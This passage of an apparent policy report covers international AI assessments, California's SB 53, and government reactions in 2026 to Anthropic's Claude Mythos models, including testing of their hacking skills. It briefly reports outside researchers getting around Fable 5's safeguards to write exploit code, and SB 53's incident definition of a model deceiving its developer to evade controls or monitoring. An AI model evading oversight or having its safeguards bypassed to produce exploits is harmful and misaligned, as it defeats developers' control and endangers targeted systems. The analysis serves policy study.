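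The second Dialogue also has slightly more to do than the first. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to create the panel. The review will take place in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and governments may use it to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments at the Dialogue can at most agree on a text for another meeting to consider, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten binding limits after an ozone assessment.

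## The California frontier AI report and the law that followed

California provides the clearest link so far between an expert report on frontier AI and a binding law. In 2025 a group of scholars advised the state's governor on how to regulate the most capable models, and three months later he signed a law that drew on their advice. Their report only loosely fits the definition of a consensus assessment. The governor chose the group's three leaders, most of the writers worked at Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and they recommended principles for legislation, which the international AI assessments are not supposed to do.

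### From one bill to the next

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. According to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), it would have imposed a form of liability as well. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill.

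Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He announced the same day that he had enlisted experts to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group.

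The bill's dates below come from FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces a new bill, SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | The experts publish a draft report |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes SB 53 |
| 17 June 2025 | The experts publish the final report |
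| 9 July 2025 | Wiener announces a much larger SB 53 |
| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes the bill and the Senate accepts its changes, by 29 votes to 8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The version of the bill that the Senate passed in May, before the final report, dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so those parts cannot have come from the report. The duty to disclose safety practices came 22 days after the report. Wiener's office said in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations.

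### What the experts concluded

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took most of their account of capabilities and risks from the first *International AI Safety Report*, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, reviewed their draft. They added newer evidence, much of it from AI companies, and cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They also acknowledged that some experts thought the most serious harms were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months.

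The report's approach was "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state should use their expertise, but outsiders must be able to check what they claim. The argument rests partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which emphasised uncertainty in public while their internal research showed that their products did harm. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco companies ever did. The final report accepts that AI companies may have different motives, but independent checks are useful even if most companies are honest, because they help distinguish those companies from the rest.

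Bommasani and colleagues cited a transparency index of 14 major developers. The average score was 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for what the developer did about them, and 15% for how people used the models and with what effects. They wanted more public information on all of these, and on training data, security and testing before release.

The California report calls third-party assessment essential because outside researchers are more numerous, more varied and less dependent on the developer. But companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers who find a flaw risk losing access or being sued. The report recommends a "safe harbour", legal protection for people who do such research in the public interest.

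Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they may not protect an employee who reports that a company released a model in violation of its own safety policy. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of disclosures, and asked whether the protections should also cover contractors.

The California report recommended that incident reporting start with a short list of clearly defined harms, so that important reports don't get lost among minor ones, and that the list be adjusted with experience. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

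Thresholds determine which companies a law covers. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to how people will use the model, and more efficient methods soon make any fixed number out of date. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute alone. They were also wary of thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build very influential models. They saw more promise in thresholds based on risk test results and a model's actual impact, though both are harder to measure.

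### What entered the law

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The table compares the report with the law's text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

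| Recommendation | Provision in SB 53 | What the law left out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety information | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Where training data comes from and how people use the models |
| Have outsiders assess risks | Large developers must explain how they use outside evaluators | Any duty to use them, and a safe harbour for researchers |
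| Protect whistleblowers | Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for serious safety risks who report a danger | Contractors and most other employees |
| Collect incident reports | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, and the public may report them too | Most near misses |
| Choose thresholds that fit the purpose and update them | The state reviews its definitions every year | Thresholds based on risk tests or numbers of users |

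The biggest gap is in the "verify" half. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with a weak plan can therefore comply if it follows the plan and doesn't mislead anyone about it.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter in some respects. One required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models*, and another let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The final law replaced that power with recommendations to the legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies lobbied to weaken the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,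 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of protected whistleblowers.

The law's opening findings name the working group and its report, and several repeat the report's principles almost word for word. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The law repeats that sentence but omits third-party evaluations.

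The most specific match between the report and SB 53 is in the provision on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues proposed three practical tests for any threshold: how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 tells the Department of Technology to consider the same three, in the same order, in its annual review, so legislators are unlikely to have arrived at the list independently.

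Some of SB 53's wording can also be traced to the *International AI Safety Report*. That report made no recommendations, but its findings reached the law through the California report, in which a second group of experts did make recommendations. The California report credits it with identifying AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. SB 53 gives the same three examples of catastrophic risk.

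### Whether California would have acted anyway

SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, which may be enough to explain why Newsom signed it. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for preventing disasters, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe their precautions. If the legislature had sent Newsom a disclosure bill in 2024, he might have signed it without any report.

But the report probably helped make the bill milder. Its main theme was transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for Wiener's expanded version. Wiener also had a tactical reason to stay close to the report, because Newsom had rejected one bill for lack of evidence and would have found it awkward to reject another that followed the advice of experts he had chosen.

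Changes in industry positions explain less about why the law passed, though industry influence better explains what it leaves out. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, which may have made the bill easier to sign but came too late to explain the July amendments. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company preferred federal rules but said that AI would not stop advancing while Washington sought a consensus. It also praised the working group's "trust but verify" approach, so the report may have contributed to the endorsement. OpenAI and other companies still had concerns about the bill, but leading developers had already begun publishing safety plans voluntarily, so complying would be a relatively small burden for them.

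The lack of federal rules is a stronger rival explanation. Newsom had written in the veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. On 1 July the US Senate voted 99–1 to reject a broad attempt to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Wiener announced the expanded bill eight days later. The Senate vote fits the bill's timing as well as the report does, though it cannot explain the bill's wording.

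California would probably have passed some kind of frontier AI law without the report, but a different one. The legislature had approved a stricter bill before the experts were appointed, and Newsom already accepted that the danger called for action, so neither needed convincing that the issue was urgent. The experts contributed a form of regulation that both could accept.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

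Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was part of a wider debate about how much governments need to know before they regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his veto message as one of several recent calls for a high standard of proof. Another was a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which are hard to reverse.

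Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence available to governments is skewed, though they do not object to evidence itself. Companies choose what to reveal. For example, Microsoft never published an explanation of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure and neglect subtler harms. A good record can also mislead. Nine successful flights of the space shuttle *Challenger* made engineers less attentive to warnings before the tenth ended in disaster.

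They also warn that industries have often used calls for more research to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco, ozone and climate. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations that it did not disclose. It is fair to criticize the article for this, but the omission doesn't show that its argument was wrong. A milder version of the same concern applies to the California report, because Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

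Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, for instance by banning a use, while process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to document risks. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue against postponing process rules for that reason, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Without them, companies may avoid recording dangers because a lawyer could later use the records against them in court.

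*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* a month after the California report, took a similar position. It argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. It also argued that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should respond by trying to find out more. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments could help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

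Bommasani and his co-authors answer the charge of delay well by arguing that evidence need not be observed harm. The California report also counts modelling, simulations and comparisons with other industries as evidence, and notes that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" is another argument for care, since a badly aimed rule can leave the real danger in place while people assume the state has dealt with it.

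Casper and colleagues' best reply is to the objection that disclosure rules start a slippery slope towards heavier regulation. They argue that disclosure would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded policymakers that those rules were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work.

By the summer of 2025, the two sides agreed on most of what a first law should contain. SB 53 includes versions of at least five of the 15 process rules that Casper and colleagues proposed: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, reporting on security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Both sides also wanted independent assessment, so the demand for evidence does not easily explain why the law leaves it out.

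The two sides still disagree about substantive rules, and neither specifies how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model. The California case gives some support to the worry about delay, because a year passed between the veto and the signing, and the state ended up with a weaker law. It will support the other side if the disclosures later lead to better-targeted rules.

### The law in late 2026

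SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the disclosure rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company just large enough to count as a large developer, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Whistleblowers can sue employers that retaliate against them.

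Anyone enforcing the law has to work with terms that are still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, examines which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety plans must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Some of its contributors also worked on the California report.

The law's definitions determine whether break-ins like those by AI agents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026 count as "critical safety incidents". If nobody dies or is injured and the damage stays below $1 billion, a break-in counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and have shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public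 records law, so outsiders will depend on the anonymised annual summaries that begin in 2027.

California has started to fill the largest gap. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audit requirements might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But Newsom signed two bills on audits in September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One creates a framework for independent audits, and the other creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. An audit system does not by itself require every frontier developer to be audited, but it provides auditors whom a later law could require companies to use.

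New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with SB 53.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those laws, a step that would require Democratic support in the Senate, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). No federal law overriding SB 53 appears to have passed by early December.

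The most detailed proposal is a draft bill that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June. It would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models but let them regulate how people use AI, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes federal requirements that closely resemble those in the California law they would replace, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The draft would require independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The audits and the ban on state rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

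## Claude Mythos and government action in 2026

In 2026 governments reacted to a single family of AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, within days, and the first officials did so within hours. California, by comparison, had taken a year to get from a veto to a law. No consensus assessment had yet covered the models. Officials relied on what Anthropic told them, a government test and, in one case, a report from another company.

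### A model its developer would not release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the affected software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system or damage it. Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability in programming and reasoning, which suggests that other developers' models would acquire them too.

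Anthropic wanted defenders to have these skills before attackers did. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use. It said a wider release of such models would require better safeguards against dangerous requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

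Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. The company published technical details of some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which will let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had the details in April. It also issued a 244-page model card describing the model's capabilities, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

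### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

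The second test is closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, which represented industrial equipment.

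The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

People described this result quite differently. The British government's announcement said that models such as Mythos had "substantially" more capability, while the communications regulator, Ofcom, called the model "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones and, in the next sentence, "a clear escalation". Quinn concluded in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the question was still unsettled. Someone has to judge what a model's test score means for a hospital or a bank, and here each reader made that judgment alone.

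The result was also soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the rise from three to six on the first network, but no model had completed the second before.

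The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its staff combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had put together:

| Skill | Evidence | Epoch AI's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known flaws | About 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3–13 months); OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1–5) | A large advance |
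| Finding unknown flaws | Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May | Very capable, but the gain over earlier models is unclear |

The second row is unclear evidence of a leap in capability because spending on the search rose at the same time. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to use them for the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, which was minor. Anthropic's most widely repeated claim, that the model found thousands of flaws, was therefore weaker evidence of a leap than its results on exploits.

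### Official actions before any assessment

| Date in 2026 | Action | Evidence officials cited |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair warn bank chiefs | Mythos Preview and similar models, in a private briefing |
| 15 April | British ministers write to business leaders | The AI Security Institute's test, in the government's announcement of the letter |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier AI | None |
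| 12 June | US Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | No details in the letter, according to Anthropic |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the restriction | Its export bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks" |

The UN panel's preliminary report, apparently the first consensus assessment to cover Mythos, came out on 1 July, the day after the last of these actions. The February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered AI-assisted hacking in general, but its evidence cut-off was four months before Anthropic's announcement.

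Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reports that the bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers were already in town, which made a same-day meeting easier. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with US officials before the announcement, so the government's response was less sudden than it looked.

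Britain's response is the most clearly documented. In their open letter *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told businesses that AI models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise. The government's announcement of the letter, published by Wired-Gov as *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cited the AI Security Institute's findings. A week later Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services and cited Anthropic's announcement, the institute's test and the ministers' letter. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had already published some advice, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, before the Mythos results came out. The centre later told all organisations to prepare for a wave of software patches, according to Computer Weekly.

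Agencies that had not tested Mythos had to rely on its developer, Anthropic. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre attributed one claim about the model to Anthropic, then stated as fact that the model had found thousands of serious flaws.

The US response nearly collapsed. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch the president sign an executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry concern that a voluntary review of new models could become a licensing system.

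Trump signed a version of the order twelve days later. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring the hacking capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A leaked draft had set 90 days. The order also rules out any mandatory licence.

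The order does not refer to Mythos or to any test or assessment, so the case for a link depends on timing and on what insiders told reporters. By early May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, were already discussing how Mythos had changed the administration's attitude and its reported plans to vet new models. But the Commerce Department had testing agreements with AI companies before the order, and Anthropic says its own cooperation goes back nearly two years. More than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had also urged him to make testing compulsory. The White House probably acted that spring because of Mythos, though the existing agreements explain much of the form its action took.

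### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

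Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without specific details of the security concern. The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Project Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Schneider adds in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently played a part.

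The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit reproduced it. These eight included Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the United States could not withdraw through an export rule.

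If that is right, attackers could get anything the controls restricted elsewhere. However, the comparison comes from the company that wanted the controls lifted. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, but this does not establish whether other models could do the same thing.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his export bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks". By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.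 DW reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode alarmed people who disagree about how much to regulate AI. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who objects to what he calls an ad hoc licensing regime, wrote in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) that officials were enforcing standards devised in secret. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but said this power should come from a law with a transparent process. The controls had cut off every foreign customer at once, and at that month's G7 summit the idea that countries should depend less on American technology "loomed large", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

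### The UN panel's account

The United Nations panel's July report covers Mythos in a box of about a page and a half. Two of the box's five examples, the OpenBSD flaw and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, also appear in Anthropic's announcement. For Linux, the panel wrote that a model had turned publicly disclosed flaws into working exploits, while Anthropic had said that in its Linux example the model found the flaws itself. Finding flaws and exploiting known ones are different skills, though the two accounts may describe different experiments.

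The box also reports that security fixes to Mozilla's Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but its own numbers amount to a rise of between 1,300% and 2,000%.

The panel left out the British test and the warning about undefended networks that came with it, as well as the doubts about whether earlier models could have found the same flaws. It therefore added little independent checking of what the developer and its partners had reported. Elsewhere in the report, the panel warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Its own contribution was to point out the political implications, namely that private companies were deciding who could use such a model and that those without access might fall behind in protecting themselves.

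At the launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models. He noted that the US government had taken Mythos and Fable 5 away, then restored them the night before the launch. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that such issues had influenced what the panel chose to investigate. Ressa pointed to the box on Mythos and said, "The facts are there."

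The facts in the box would not have helped anyone judge the controls. The panel's figures ran only through May, so they could not cover the June releases, the Amazon report or whether weaker models could do the same. A government that wanted an independent answer on 12 June needed it within days.

### Why one model moved Washington

In February 2026 the US government withheld its support from the *International AI Safety Report* and voted against the UN panel's membership. Two months later its Treasury secretary warned banks about an AI model. Vice President JD Vance, who had been dismissive of AI safety in Paris the year before, told AI company chiefs that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. That account comes from SarkariForms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, which appears to be an unofficial copy of a newspaper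 article. Rinehart quotes an acquaintance in national security as saying that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". The remark is an exaggeration and describes policy circles rather than the public, but it fits the order of events.

The February report had already told governments that AI agents could find most of the flaws in a test on real software. Anthropic's announcement was far more salient, in Cash and colleagues' terms, because it concerned a particular model that could find flaws in the systems banks were using that week. It also said that other developers would soon have models with the same skills, while assessments of AI have mostly left the question of timing open.

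The comparison is not entirely fair to the assessments. The capability had grown since February, so officials were reacting to new evidence as well as a different source. The Trump administration had also objected to the UN's involvement in AI, an objection that didn't apply to a private briefing about an American company's model. The administration might have listened to a panel of American experts.

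One drawback of the private briefing in April was that smaller banks, and anyone who might have disputed the evidence, were absent. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, says that five bank chiefs attended. The Technology Policy Institute argues that the government keeps making such decisions without the research to support them, and proposes an independent institution to provide it.

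### Was the warning an advertisement?

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is extremely capable. Restricting access keeps most critics from testing the model. ABI Research adds that Anthropic was short of computing power, which gave it another reason to serve only a few customers.

Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, but this only partly rebuts the charge of exaggeration, because scarcity can raise the value of a later release. The outside evidence is more convincing. The British institute, which had no product to sell, found a clear improvement on earlier models. Epoch AI examined the charge and concluded that the capabilities were more than hype, though it doubted part of the evidence.

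In April, Anthropic gained attention by emphasising what Mythos could do. By June its interest had reversed, and it needed to persuade the government that a way around Fable 5's safeguards was minor. Both claims can be true, because the technique unlocked only routine skills. But officials could not safely rely on the company's word either time, and the independent testers who could check it had depended on Anthropic for access before release.

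### What a striking case can hide

A single dramatic model can also draw attention away from other systems and other dangers. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview in hacking skill, but governments did not react comparably when OpenAI released it to the public. The export controls covered two Anthropic models, although Anthropic said competitors' models could do the same work. The June executive order directs agencies to measure only hacking skills, so dangerous knowledge of biology would not make a model "covered".

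A vivid case can help by getting officials to look at a trend they had neglected. Ofcom's letter presented Mythos as part of a rapidly accelerating trend. The British institute's advice to install security updates and control access to systems helps against any model. A testing process created for one danger can also expand to others, though the order does not provide for that.

The June dispute showed that officials and companies also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If weaker models can reproduce the Amazon result, it would score low on the first criterion. Involving experts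 from outside the industry could give the scale more authority, since several of the companies drafting it build the models whose bypasses it would score.

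## Why frontier AI is harder to assess than ozone, climate or mirror bacteria

The table compares frontier AI with the three other subjects. The last row gives one well-documented decision for each.

| | Ozone | Climate | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What scientists could observe | CFCs in the air and, later, measured ozone loss | Temperatures, sea level and greenhouse gases | No organism, only its molecular parts | Test results and some incidents |
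| Who held the data | Mostly public agencies | Mostly public agencies and universities | Laboratories that publish their work | Mostly the developers |
| How fast the subject changed | Over decades | Over decades | No organism expected for at least ten years | Over months |
| Cost of acting | Low for the main producers | Very high | Close to nothing | Modest for disclosure rules, high for limits on development |
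| Time from assessment to decision | About a year and a half, to the Montreal Protocol | Eight months, to Britain's net-zero law | 19 months, to the US funding rule | About three months, to California's law |

Frontier AI is not the most extreme case in every row. Biologists had no mirror bacterium to examine, but they could still call for a ban because it would cost so little. Climate scientists had to justify a very high cost, but they had decades of public measurements. Anyone who wants to limit frontier AI development has to justify a high cost with evidence that is mostly private and soon out of date.

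The main problem is that AI capabilities can change fast enough to make an assessment outdated even when governments act quickly. The CFCs that scientists described in 1986 were still in the atmosphere when governments met in Montreal the next year. California's legislature took only about three months to act, but if the length of tasks that AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months, that length grew by roughly 35 to 70% in that time.

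### The arithmetic of pace

The range of four to seven months comes from a study of software tasks that the United Nations panel cites. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows in *m* months by a factor of

$$2^{m/d}$$

The table applies this to four delays.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (evidence cut-off to publication, 2026 *International AI Safety Report*) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
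| 7 months (evidence cut-off to publication, 2026 ozone assessment) | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years (a typical IPCC cycle) | about 1,250 times | about 260,000 times |

A seven-month lag does no harm to an ozone report, but at these rates it would leave an AI report describing systems with half the current time horizon or less. Over six years, a time horizon of half an hour would grow to about four working months at the slower rate and about 65 working years at the faster one. Testers could not measure the second figure, because nobody could time a person on a task that takes a whole career.

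The six-year figures illustrate the problem and are not a forecast, partly because small differences in the doubling time compound into very large differences in growth. When METR (2026) updated its tests in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over six years, a doubling time of 196 days gives growth of about 2,300 times, while 89 days gives about 26 million times.

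The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and the drop to 131 days came largely from adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising others. With the new set, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR relied on estimates of the time needed.

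Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises at a steady rate with the time a task takes people. For tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in earlier years.

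Even so, an assessment on the IPCC's six-year cycle would be badly out of date under almost any assumption except that progress nearly stops. METR has found no evidence that growth in the time horizon is slowing, but even if doubling took 21 months, three times the longer estimate, the horizon would grow elevenfold in six years.

### How published findings have aged

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* contained the finding that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That figure assumes an 80% success rate and evidence from before December 2025. Estimates for the following months, also at 80%, point in opposite directions:

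| Period | Horizon at 80% success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 30 minutes | Bengio and colleagues, from tests on software tasks |
| February 2026 | 90 minutes | Metavert's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from METR's tests |
| September 2026 | 26.7 hours | Naam's reconstruction from scores on other benchmarks |
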